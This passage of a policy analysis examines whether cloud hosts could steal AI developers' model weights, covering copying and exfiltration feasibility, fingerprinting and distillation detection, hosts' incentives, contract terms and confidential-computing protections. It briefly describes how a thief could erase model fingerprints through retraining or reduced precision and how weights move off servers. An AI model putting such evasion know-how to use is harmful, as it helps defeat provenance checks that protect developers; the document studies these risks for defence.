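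Those teardowns identified the factory, but similar images could also help a designer compare a suspect chip with one of its own. *ICMarks* (2024) proposes hiding a signature in the positions of the circuits so that the designer could prove ownership of a layout. But published methods lag behind the industry. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on the kind of transistor that manufacturers introduced around 2012, and none on its successor.

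A rival could also study a stolen layout for ideas without copying anything recognizable, which would be much harder to prove. But its engineers might need months to learn anything useful, and by then the chip could be on sale. An altered copy would take years to bring to market and would probably have to compete with the original's successor.

### From copied weights to a profit

A host has far less to do. It copies the weights, loads them onto its own machines and uses the answers.

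A model's parameters are the individual numbers that training adjusts. A trillion parameters, at one byte each, fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so it moves the whole model in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Many connections inside AI data centers run at 400 gigabits a second and would need 20 seconds.

The size of a model's weight file is an obstacle to hackers, who have to get it out of the data center without anyone noticing the traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies an attacker who has broken into a server but can't physically plug a USB drive into it. A host's staff can, and a host that wants to run the model itself doesn't need to take the weights out of the building. Unless encryption keeps the weights unreadable while they are in use, the host can easily copy them.

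The host also has most of what it needs to run the model. It owns the chips and the power supply, it can download good free software for running large models, and the tenant's own code is on its machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ many engineers who run large models. A neocloud has fewer, but its staff help tenants with similar problems every day. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, write that a leading model's weight file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability".

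A host could benefit from a stolen model without selling anything. It could have the model write its code, plan its experiments or produce training examples for its own next model. If the host used the model only internally, no outsider could buy a copy to take apart.

Hosts may gain less from stealing weights than it seems, however, because the three hyperscalers already sell Claude and their engineers can use it as paying customers. Stolen weights would save them the fee and let them retrain the model or remove its safeguards. They could also train their own models on its answers, which developers' terms usually forbid. A tenant's unreleased models are probably the most tempting to steal, since the host can't buy access to them.

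### Recognizing a stolen or imitated model

Researchers have been looking for an equivalent of the chip teardown for models. One approach, fingerprinting, tests whether someone made a suspect model by altering another model's weights. It works well when investigators can read the suspect model's weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods that can only query the model are less reliable, because its answers vary.

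A thief can also disturb a model's fingerprint. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) warns that further training, or storing the weights with fewer digits, can erase some fingerprints, and that others falsely match unrelated models. Newer methods try to fix these problems. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by the internal patterns that lead them to refuse harmful requests, and traced 76 altered models to their origins with high accuracy. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) adds statistical guarantees, whereas many earlier methods only picked the most similar candidate.

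Other tests look for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a model with an earlier version of itself and measures which candidate "teacher" model's answers the newer version has come to prefer. The method identifies the right teacher with near-perfect accuracy, but the investigator needs both versions. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) needs only text that the models produce now. In tests on public models descended from those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it picked the documented teacher every time, even after other groups had trained the models further. However, the true teacher was always among the candidates, which an investigator can't assume.

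These tests could help if a host put a stolen model on the market or trained a product on its answers. They would not help if the host kept the model private, because the tenant could not inspect its weights or query it. Even a positive result might not prove theft. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* notes that many models already have complicated lineages, and a host that resells Claude could offer innocent reasons for a resemblance. If the host had used the stolen model only to suggest better experiments, the host's product might show no trace of it.

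Developers have caught outsiders distilling their models mainly because the outsiders must send their questions through the developer's own service, where they leave a record. Distillation takes millions of questions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By September, US security agencies were accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

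A host can help catch outsiders who extract data from a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. But a host that copied the weights itself would not need to query the model, and it would hold the most useful records of the copying.

### The reputation condition for a host

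A supplier stays honest when its gain from betraying customers, G, is less than its expected loss, q × f × V, where q is the chance of discovery, f is the share of business it would then lose, and V is the value of its future profit. An AI host may have much less to lose than TSMC.

International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all its capacity is running. Suppose a host receives that amount from its only tenant, keeps 30 percent as profit and expects the business to last three years. Without discounting future profits, V is $3.1 billion × 36 × 0.3, or about $33 billion. If the tenant has a one in ten chance of discovering a theft and would then take all its business elsewhere, the host expects to lose about $3.3 billion by stealing. With the same q and f, TSMC would expect to lose $55 billion.

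| Assumption | q | f | V | Theft pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1 in 10 | 1 | $33 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Discovery more likely | 1 in 2 | 1 | $33 billion | $17 billion |
| Discovery very unlikely | 1 in 100 | 1 | $33 billion | $330 million |
| Profit margin of 10 percent | 1 in 10 | 1 | $11 billion | $1.1 billion |
| New tenant takes over after three months | 1 in 10 | 1/12 | $33 billion | $280 million |
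| Ten equal tenants, all of which would leave | 1 in 10 | 1 | $335 billion | $33 billion |

Nobody has published a figure for G. As a rough guide, Anthropic spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A competitor that stole the resulting models would save only part of that sum, since it would still need to do its own research, but in the main example the theft would be profitable if it saved a little over half. A host with no AI lab would gain far less, unless it sold the weights to a company that had one.

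In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a similar calculation about Microsoft, a hyperscaler. He supposed that 30 percent of its share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Anthropic's weights would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and that the chance of getting caught was under 10 percent. The expected gain would be 3 percent of Microsoft's value. If the chance of getting caught were 10 percent, the theft would pay unless exposure destroyed more than 30 percent of the company's value. Habryka thought Microsoft might get away with blaming an individual.

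The entrepreneur Max Hodak found the idea absurd. He replied that Microsoft would lose far more from exposure than it could gain, that executives would face prison, and that the chance of Microsoft having a team to spy on its own American customers was about zero. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests with much less to gain, though the company was caught. Habryka, a well-informed outsider, guessed that there was a 6 percent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. Hodak is probably right that most executives would never consider it, but a tenant that counts on this is relying on their character rather than on the host having more to lose than gain.

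### If AI progress becomes very fast

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Habryka that he doubted executives would approve such a theft, "at least until/unless AI capabilities are far beyond today's". An intelligence explosion, in which AI greatly speeds up its own development, could produce such capabilities. It would affect every term in the condition.

G would probably rise the most. A stolen model that could do the work of leading AI researchers would help the host build a better model, which could then help build the next. The host decides who gets its chips, and it could run as many copies of the stolen model as it had chips for.

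The chance of discovery is a deterrent only if discovery would come soon enough. Discovery after almost two years, as in TSMC's 2-nanometer case, wouldn't deter a host that expected the race to be over within a year. The host would also have less reason to fear losing the developer as a tenant, because the developer could hardly stop work for months to move to other data centers while its rivals pulled ahead.

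V could rise or fall. Computing would become more valuable, so the host might charge much higher rents, but it might also expect to collect them for less time. In the main example, the host earns $930 million a month from its tenant. If it expected rental income to matter for only six more months, V would be about $5.6 billion, and the expected loss from stealing would fall to about $560 million.

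Some people even expect that whoever gained a decisive lead in an intelligence explosion would dominate the economy. A host would no longer need tenants if it won that race, and might have little business left to protect if it lost. V would then be close to zero when G was largest.

A tenant that expected its host to betray it during an intelligence explosion would want to leave beforehand, and a host that expected the tenant to leave would have less reason to be honest in the meantime. Klein and Leffler describe the same problem for a firm in its last year of trading. The problem is milder here because nobody knows when or whether such a period will begin. It would worsen if both sides came to think the explosion was a few months away.

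A decisive lead is far from certain, though. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argues that China's shortage of AI chips, which may last for years, could be critical if AI transforms the world soon. The leading American companies all have large numbers of chips, and governments could intervene against any of them. Copying a tenant's model would only bring the host level with the tenant. To get ahead, the host would need better methods or more computing power, and it might be tempted to take back the tenant's machines. The tenant would notice immediately but might not be able to do anything about it.

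### Why a host might still hold back

Weights lose their value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that effective compute, the computing power behind leading models adjusted for better methods, has been growing more than tenfold a year. A model stolen today may be unremarkable within a year. But a host that holds every new version can steal again, though each theft adds to the risk of discovery. If each theft had an independent one in ten chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one discovery over six thefts would be 47 percent. And in an intelligence explosion, a few months with the best model might be enough to make a single theft worthwhile.

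A developer's staff and methods matter as well as its weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, weights let a thief use one model, while the know-how behind them can improve many generations of models. Without that know-how, a neocloud with a copy of Claude couldn't easily build Claude's successor. The need for know-how protects a tenant much less against Google, which has some of the world's best AI researchers. It would also protect less against anyone if the stolen model could do the research itself.

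A host with many tenants has more to lose if they would all leave, as the example with ten tenants shows. The hyperscalers also store files for banks, hospitals and governments, which would be alarmed to learn that their supplier reads its customers' data. The hyperscalers' V is therefore much larger than any AI contract. More AI tenants also give the host more models to steal, but a second leading model probably adds less to G than the first.

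Finally, a company can't easily hide the large-scale use of a stolen model from its own employees. Somebody has to assign the chips, load the weights and explain where the answers come from. Suppose 200 people know, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87 percent. With only ten people it is about 10 percent, but ten people can do much less with a model today than a whole research division can.

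For now, this may be the best protection a tenant has, because a host has to tell more people to gain more from the theft. It works less well at a company that resells the tenant's model, where thousands of servers run it legitimately and a few more wouldn't look odd. It would also weaken as AI agents took over research, because ten people could then direct thousands of copies of the stolen model.

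## What AI hosts promise and where they compete with their tenants

The leading AI developers have accepted weaker promises from their hosts than chip designers get from foundries, although a dishonest host is a greater threat to an AI developer than a dishonest foundry is to a chip designer.

### Investors, resellers and rivals

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its initial public offering, which had to list the risks to its business. The prospectus describes the three hyperscalers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It warns that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favor their own models. They could do so through prices, product placement, integration with other software or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's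 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that any host has done these things, though Anthropic's lawyers evidently didn't think its contracts ruled them out.

The hosts resell Claude. A company that already uses Amazon's cloud, for example, can buy Claude through the same account, and Amazon sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. A host can therefore learn, without access to Claude's weights, which companies buy Claude through its cloud, how much they use and what they pay. That information would be useful to Google's salespeople for Gemini, its own model. Sales through the three hosts made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic's revenue in that half was $16.3 billion, according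 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so about $7.8 billion came through the hosts.

Reselling also gives the hosts a reason to want Claude to succeed. The fees Anthropic pays its sales partners, which include the three hosts, rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

Owning shares in a tenant works in the same direction. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, Amazon owned roughly 9 percent of it and Google at least 6.6 percent, by Bloomberg's calculations. Amazon also held notes that could convert into another 11 percent. In November, seven companies, including Google and Microsoft, together bought about $26 billion of new Anthropic shares (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that these Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, so they give the hosts no say in how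 their tenant runs its business.

At the offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, and Amazon's 9 percent stake was worth about $125 billion. If Amazon did something that halved Anthropic's value, it would lose over $60 billion on that stake. The stake is a much weaker safeguard against Amazon taking profit from Anthropic, because for every dollar it took, Amazon would lose only about nine cents through its shares, or 20 cents if it had converted the notes.

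Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the computers. Long contracts help ensure continued service, but they make it harder for a tenant to punish a host by leaving. A tenant that suspected a leak but couldn't prove it might have to pay for the old computers and the new ones at once. Anthropic says that moving its work would also be "costly, time-consuming" and might make its computing less efficient.

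The US Federal Trade Commission investigated such partnerships before they grew to this size. Its staff used legal powers to demand information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and published a report in January 2025. As Lee (2026) recounts in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, the staff documented equity stakes, revenue sharing and developers' promises to spend the investors' money on the investors' own clouds. The staff also warned that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others might not be able to get.

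Some of that information comes from ordinary cooperation. Amazon's engineers work with Anthropic on future versions of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and need to know how Claude runs on the current version to do this well. The Commission's staff described a risk and didn't accuse any of the companies of misusing what they knew.

### Who gets Google's chips

Google's AI lab, search engine and cloud customers compete for the same chips. Some of Google's AI researchers feel they lose out to paying customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). One of them, Andrew Dai, left because he didn't expect to get enough computing power for a project on how models understand images. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, left for OpenAI soon after Google cut his team's computing allocation in favor of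 another project, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

These departures suggest that Google doesn't simply serve its own staff first. But they are weak evidence of even-handedness, because Dai and Shazeer were competing with Google's main projects as well as with its tenants. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, has said that leaders concentrate on giving Google DeepMind what it needs to build cutting-edge models. A tenant with a signed contract should still get the chips it has paid for. Favoritism is more likely when Google divides up new chips it hasn't yet promised to anyone, and outsiders don't see how it decides.

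### What hosts may read

The hyperscalers promise secrecy. In its standard customer agreement, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises not to access or use customers' content except to maintain or provide the service or to obey the law. Google's cloud terms also bar it from training AI models on customers' data without permission, and Microsoft limits its use of customers' data in a similar way. Model weights count as content. Leading AI developers negotiate their own contracts, which may well be stricter, but most of the details are confidential.

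An exception for providing the service is hard to avoid, since an engineer may have to open a tenant's files to repair a fault. The tenant has to trust the host's account of why the engineer opened them. Hosts also promise much less about the records they make for themselves, such as how many chips a tenant used, for how long, and how much data moved between them. If a host saw a tenant run 100,000 chips almost without a break for three months, it could guess that a new model was coming and roughly how much computing had gone into it.

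A host can learn a good deal about a customer from its own business records. In 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, said it hadn't looked at the customer's content, and found support for parts of the report in its business records. In September it switched off some of the unit's services. Many people approved, but the decision also shows that a host can judge for itself whether a customer has broken its rules and act before any court has heard the case.

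### Microsoft's license to OpenAI's work

Microsoft has little reason to steal OpenAI's models, because it has a license to use them. Under an October 2025 agreement, its rights to OpenAI's models and products last until 2032. They also cover models built after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They do not cover OpenAI's consumer devices.

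The agreement also gave Microsoft the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that AGI had arrived, whichever came first. These research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for its own use. The companies kept the 2032 date when they ended Microsoft's exclusivity in 2026.

The same agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which earlier terms had restricted. Microsoft has since put more effort into its own models. Microsoft, which may read OpenAI's methods, is therefore one of OpenAI's hosts, one of its largest shareholders and a direct competitor.

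None of this breaks a promise, since OpenAI sold these rights for money and computing that it badly needed. As long as Microsoft stays within the license, OpenAI's main concern is whether it got a good price. The arrangement is more awkward for Microsoft's other tenants. Microsoft also runs Claude, so its staff are allowed to study OpenAI's weights but must leave Claude's alone, perhaps in the same building. Microsoft's license to new OpenAI models also ends in 2032. If it is still running OpenAI's models then, it will have much more to gain from looking at them.

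### A rival as landlord

SpaceX signed its first agreement with Anthropic on May 3, 2026, and the companies announced it three days later. The announcement mentioned only Colossus 1, but SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes agreements that also gave Anthropic capacity at Colossus II. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, a rival to Anthropic's models, at the same site.

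Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what the two companies told investors.

| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion, by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Length | Through May 2029 | Into 2029 |
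| Fixed period | First three months | Until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Ending it afterwards | Either side, on 90 days' notice | Either side, on 90 days' notice |

The agreements are less firm than their totals suggest. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the first group of computers in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May. Anthropic expects full delivery in December, so at the full rate it would pay at most $18.6 billion over the six months through May, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion.

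Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short commitment, explaining that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back", according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. He also promised a reasonable off-ramp. A few days later, SpaceX's lawyers told the US stock market regulator that the company didn't have to publish the contracts because, if they ended, it could easily rent the computers to someone else or use them for its own models.

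By the third quarter, SpaceX had more revenue at risk if its tenants left. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. Google pays another $920 million a month, and it too can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

Anthropic would struggle to replace the computers in the spring of 2027. About $214 billion of its roughly $895 billion in total commitments either depends on conditions such as a supplier finding money or a building, or is in contracts that someone can already cancel. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that $214 billion by the end of September 2027, so most of the capacity will probably come later. Its firmer contracts will deliver some computing before then,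 but Anthropic presumably already has plans for it.

In a post reproduced in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), Musk also claimed the right to take the computers back if a tenant's AI acted in ways that "harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. The terms Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the filings don't mention such a right. After the fixed periods, SpaceX won't need one, because it can end the deal by giving notice without a reason.

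In the same post, Musk compared the deal to SpaceX launching competitors' satellites on what he called fair terms. The comparison is good in some ways, because SpaceX owns Starlink, which sells internet access from orbit, and has still launched satellites for two competitors, OneWeb and Amazon. OneWeb turned to SpaceX in 2022, after losing its Russian rockets because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and SpaceX put the satellites into orbit as agreed. But SpaceX gives up control of a customer's satellite within minutes of liftoff and can't take the orbit back, while Anthropic's models stay on SpaceX's machines for as long as the contract lasts.

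SpaceX's reasons for renting out its computers have changed since May. At first, it seems to have had a data center it couldn't use well. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other sites. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at Wharton, thought the deal made Grok less likely to stay among the leading models, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

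By November, SpaceX was getting more than half its revenue from renting computers to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk had told engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offense and had sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects, including the image and video generator Grok Imagine. He warned that renting out computers might be more profitable than developing new AI.

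If this continues, SpaceX will have more rent to lose and less use for a stolen model, so Anthropic will have better reason to trust it. But SpaceX hasn't given up on AI products. It has signed a merger agreement with Cursor, whose coding tool competes with Claude Code. A company that has fallen behind in AI might also be more tempted than a leader to copy a better model.

### Neoclouds and their owners

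CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale don't sell leading general models, which makes them more neutral than a hyperscaler. But that neutrality mostly reflects their current business. They could start selling models without breaking any pledge like TSMC's promise not to compete with its customers.

CoreWeave has already moved closer to its tenants' work. In 2025 it bought Weights & Biases, whose software records details of training runs, including the settings and how well the model learned. AI developers, including OpenAI, have used it to compare experiments. Customers can run the software on machines they choose, but those who store their records with CoreWeave give it some of the know-how that a model's weights alone don't reveal. CoreWeave also bought OpenPipe, which helps companies train AI agents. Both purchases make sense for a host that wants to sell more than bare machines, and Arm took similar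 small steps before it sold a finished chip.

Nvidia owns shares in all three companies and supplies their most important chips. It also publishes Nemotron, a family of models that anyone can download. Nvidia gives these models away largely to encourage people to buy chips. Because it sells chips to nearly every AI developer, it would take a great risk by using a neocloud to spy on one. It has more opportunity for favoritism, because it can influence which neocloud gets the newest chips first. A tenant may also own part of its host. OpenAI received CoreWeave shares as part of a contract in 2025, and Anthropic might reasonably ask whether that affects who gets the next data center.

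Oracle is much larger than these companies and has other businesses, chiefly databases. It rents enormous amounts of computing to OpenAI and resells other developers' models, but has no leading model of its own. In December 2025, after Oracle sold its stake in the chip designer Ampere, its chairman, Larry Ellison, announced a policy of "chip neutrality". He meant that Oracle would buy from any chipmaker its customers preferred. The policy doesn't cover how Oracle treats those customers.

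Core Scientific, which used to mine Bitcoin, plans to be a "pure-play high-density colocation provider" by 2027, according to Benzinga's *Core Scientific Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. A colocation provider supplies the building, power and cooling, and the customer brings the computers. Core Scientific's main customer is CoreWeave, so an AI developer at one of these sites deals with CoreWeave and may know little about the company that controls access to the building. Core Scientific uses "pure-play" to tell investors where its revenue comes from, whereas TSMC's customers take the word as a promise that TSMC won't compete with them.

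The neoclouds' greatest weakness is financing. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, according to the newsletter thezvi. But Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find the financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal will lapse if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the site, as Cape Fear Advisors reports. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose only business is AI data centers, and that he expected most neoclouds to fail or merge. He has an interest in saying this because he competes with them for tenants. If he is even partly right, the hosts with the fewest conflicts of interest are also the most likely to fail or be taken over by a rival.

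### How a host could bind itself

A host that wanted to go further than TSMC could write the pledge into its charter, the company's founding document. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, the board and a majority of the votes can normally change the charter, so they could later remove a simple ban on selling models. But a charter can also require the consent of a special class of shareholder. Anthropic has used a special class of stock for a different purpose, issuing it to a trust of people with no financial interest in the company so that the trust can elect most of the board. A host could give an independent trust a single share with a veto over any move into AI models. Tenants would be poor holders of that share because they compete with one another and might use the veto to bargain for chips.

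A contract is easier to arrange. In Mondaq's *Portability Of AI Compute Infrastructure In AI Acquisitions*, lawyers who advise on AI computing contracts report that hosts often forbid tenants to transfer their contracts without the host's consent, and that some contracts end or become more expensive when the tenant changes hands. A tenant could in turn ask for the right to leave and recover its deposits if the host launched a competing model or a rival developer bought the host. The notice periods would have to be unequal to be of much use. A tenant might need to be able to leave in 90 days but would want at least a year's notice before the host could evict it.

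Both versions of the pledge need a definition of a competing model. A ban on all AI would stop a host from using a small model to predict hardware failures, and a ban on "frontier models" would invite disputes every year about which models count. TSMC's pledge was easier to define because a chip sold under TSMC's own name is easy to recognize. The AI host's pledge would also have to cover ownership, or the host could stay out of AI while its largest shareholder sold models.

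A hyperscaler could become neutral only through a spin-off. Google would have to put its cloud business or its AI lab under separate owners, even though its search engine depends on the lab's models and the lab helps design its chips. The same shareholders would still own both companies at first, but the managers of each would soon have separate careers and bonuses. Google already has more demand for its chips than it can meet, so extra rent from tenants seems unlikely to persuade it to split up.

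A neocloud would give up much less than a hyperscaler. It would lose the chance to sell models later, and perhaps some investors who hoped it would. It would also have to be careful with acquisitions like Weights & Biases. In return, it might attract tenants that are nervous about hyperscalers.

### Whether tenants would pay for it

If a tenant thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year that its host will steal a model, and the theft would cost the tenant $20 billion, it should pay up to $200 million a year to remove that risk. Anthropic's bill from SpaceX will be about $37 billion a year, so on a bill that size a neutral host could charge about half a percent more. If the chance were 5 percent and the cost $50 billion, the premium could rise to $2.5 billion, or nearly 7 percent. A tenant that expected an intelligence explosion might pay far more.

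These premiums are small beside recent changes in the price of computing. The cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year, according to SemiAnalysis. Hindustan Times reports that some startups are so short of capacity that they sign with hosts that lack proper security. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, and said this cost significantly more than computing under its long contracts. SpaceX received about the same amount from its largest customer that quarter. Neither company has said that these are the same purchases, but if they are, Anthropic paid extra to rent from SpaceX, a competitor, because SpaceX had machines ready.

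The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's plan to lease computers at sites run by outside partners, which shows that a large developer will commit huge sums partly to depend less on hosts that compete with it. But Anthropic also expects those computers to be cheaper than its short-term ones, so it is unclear how much of the money is for neutrality.

### Rivals that trade anyway

People who think the worry is exaggerated can point out that rivals already buy computing from each other. Netflix has long run most of its service on AWS, although Amazon also sells films and television. Google rents from SpaceX and hosts Anthropic, and Anthropic rents from four competitors. There is no publicly known case of a hyperscaler opening a rival's files to copy a product. The companies also need each other, and a theft would endanger those relationships. In Marketplace's *Circular spaghetti* (2026),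 the technology researcher David Widder describes them as allies on some questions and competitors on others.

The opposing view is that tenants put up with their hosts because they have nowhere else to go. Widder estimates that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about two thirds of the cloud computing market. A developer that refused to rent from rivals would have to train smaller models or wait for a neocloud to finish building, and it might go out of business first. On this view, Anthropic's contracts don't show that it trusts its hosts, just as OneWeb's launches with SpaceX didn't show that it trusted SpaceX.

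The best test of how much customers mind a host that competes with them is what they do when they have a choice. In 2017, when cloud computing was plentiful, Walmart told some of its technology suppliers not to run its applications on AWS because it didn't want sensitive data on a competitor's machines. Microsoft's cloud was a good substitute, and Walmart later became one of its large customers. Netflix, which also competes with Amazon, had the same choice and stayed with AWS. So some companies, but not all, will avoid a rival's computers when they can easily do so. AI developers have had no comparable choice since the shortage began. If it ends, a neutral host may attract customers it can't attract now, though its rents will probably have fallen by then too.

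The last row of the table describes a host that doesn't exist yet.

| Host | Not competing | Keeping secrets | Even-handed treatment | Continued service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft | All three sell models | Standard terms limit access to content; Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models | Their own labs and products want the same chips | Long contracts, some into the 2030s |
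| SpaceX | Sells Grok, but has cut some AI projects | Detailed terms aren't public | Musk promises fair terms; nobody outside can check | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale | No leading models, and no lasting bar to selling them | Depends on contracts; CoreWeave also sells software that records experiments | Some tenants and suppliers own shares | Depends on financing and finished buildings |
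| Oracle | No leading model | Depends on contracts | "Chip neutrality" covers suppliers only | Other businesses help support it |
| Neocloud with a binding charter | A trust could veto a change | Same access as any host, but less reason to misuse it | Would need an outside auditor | Long notice for tenants, but still at risk of running out of money |

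## Hardware that stops the host from reading the weights

A charter or contract gives a host reasons not to read a tenant's weights, but its staff could still read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. It keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the machine that the operator shouldn't be able to open.

Chip foundries can't offer a similar protection for customers' designs. TSMC has to read a layout file to check it, correct the shapes and write the masks. An AI host only has to supply working machines, so nobody at the host needs to read the weights, although the GPUs must read them to produce an answer.

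Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with data that stays encrypted, but it is far too slow for AI hosting. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for private AI services, reports that one such system produced about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 300-word answer would take about half an hour. Confidential computing is much faster because it decrypts the weights, but the tenant then has to trust the hardware that hides them from the host.

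### How encrypted weights reach the host's GPUs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could run a model on a host's machines without showing it to the host. Pattern Labs is a security company, now called Irregular. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The tenant encrypts the finished weights and copies the encrypted file to the host's storage. The host can copy the file but can't read it.
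2. The host starts a small program inside an enclave, a protected area of the server. The hardware blocks all other software on the machine from the enclave's memory, including the operating system and the administrators' tools.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement containing it. This is the attestation. It also contains a new public key, which anyone can use to lock a message that only the enclave can open.
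4. The tenant's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the tenant approved. If the host has changed a single line of the program, the fingerprints differ and the server refuses to continue.
5. If both checks succeed, the key server locks the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it. The host's network carries the message, but the host can't open it.
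6. The enclave decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the GPU, which has a protected area of its own. Readable weights exist only inside the two protected areas.

Using the host's own key service is easiest, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. A tenant can instead run its own key server, although building a secure one is difficult. The tenant can then record every key the server releases and disconnect the server when no machine needs a key. A tenant that rented 1,000 servers and received 1,001 key requests would know that something was wrong.

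The program in the enclave also needs checking, since a program that can decrypt the weights could send them elsewhere. Reading its source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it could add something. The tenant and the host can each compile the code and check that the results are identical.

### Whom the tenant still has to trust

The tenant still has to trust the company that designed the processor, whoever wrote its firmware (the built-in software that starts it), and whoever holds its signing keys. An attacker with a leaked signing key could fake an attestation. If the server pairs an Nvidia GPU with an Intel or AMD processor, the tenant has to trust two chip companies.

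Trusting the chip company instead of the host may be a good trade. Chip companies sell to many competing AI developers, as TSMC does, and would lose business from all of them if somebody found a deliberate back door. They also have less use for a stolen model than a host that has its own leading AI lab.

The trade is worse when the host designs its own chips. Anthropic runs much of its work on chips designed by Amazon and Google. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reports learning at an October 2025 workshop that Google's AI chips didn't yet support confidential computing. Amazon does offer protection, but it also designs the chips, writes the firmware and runs the building, so a tenant that distrusts Amazon still has to rely on it.

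### What Amazon, Nvidia and Apple have built

Amazon introduced its Nitro system in 2017. Separate cards handle each server's storage and network traffic, and the software that divides the server among customers has no login. AWS states that even its most privileged operators can use only a limited set of logged maintenance commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. According to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), Amazon has also written these limits into its service terms.

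Amazon hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design of its Nitro System in late 2022. Redford (2023) announced the results in *Public Report*, and AWS quotes the finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System" that would undermine Amazon's claims. The review is better evidence than Amazon's word alone, but it covered only the design, so it can't show that every server matches that design or that later changes are safe.

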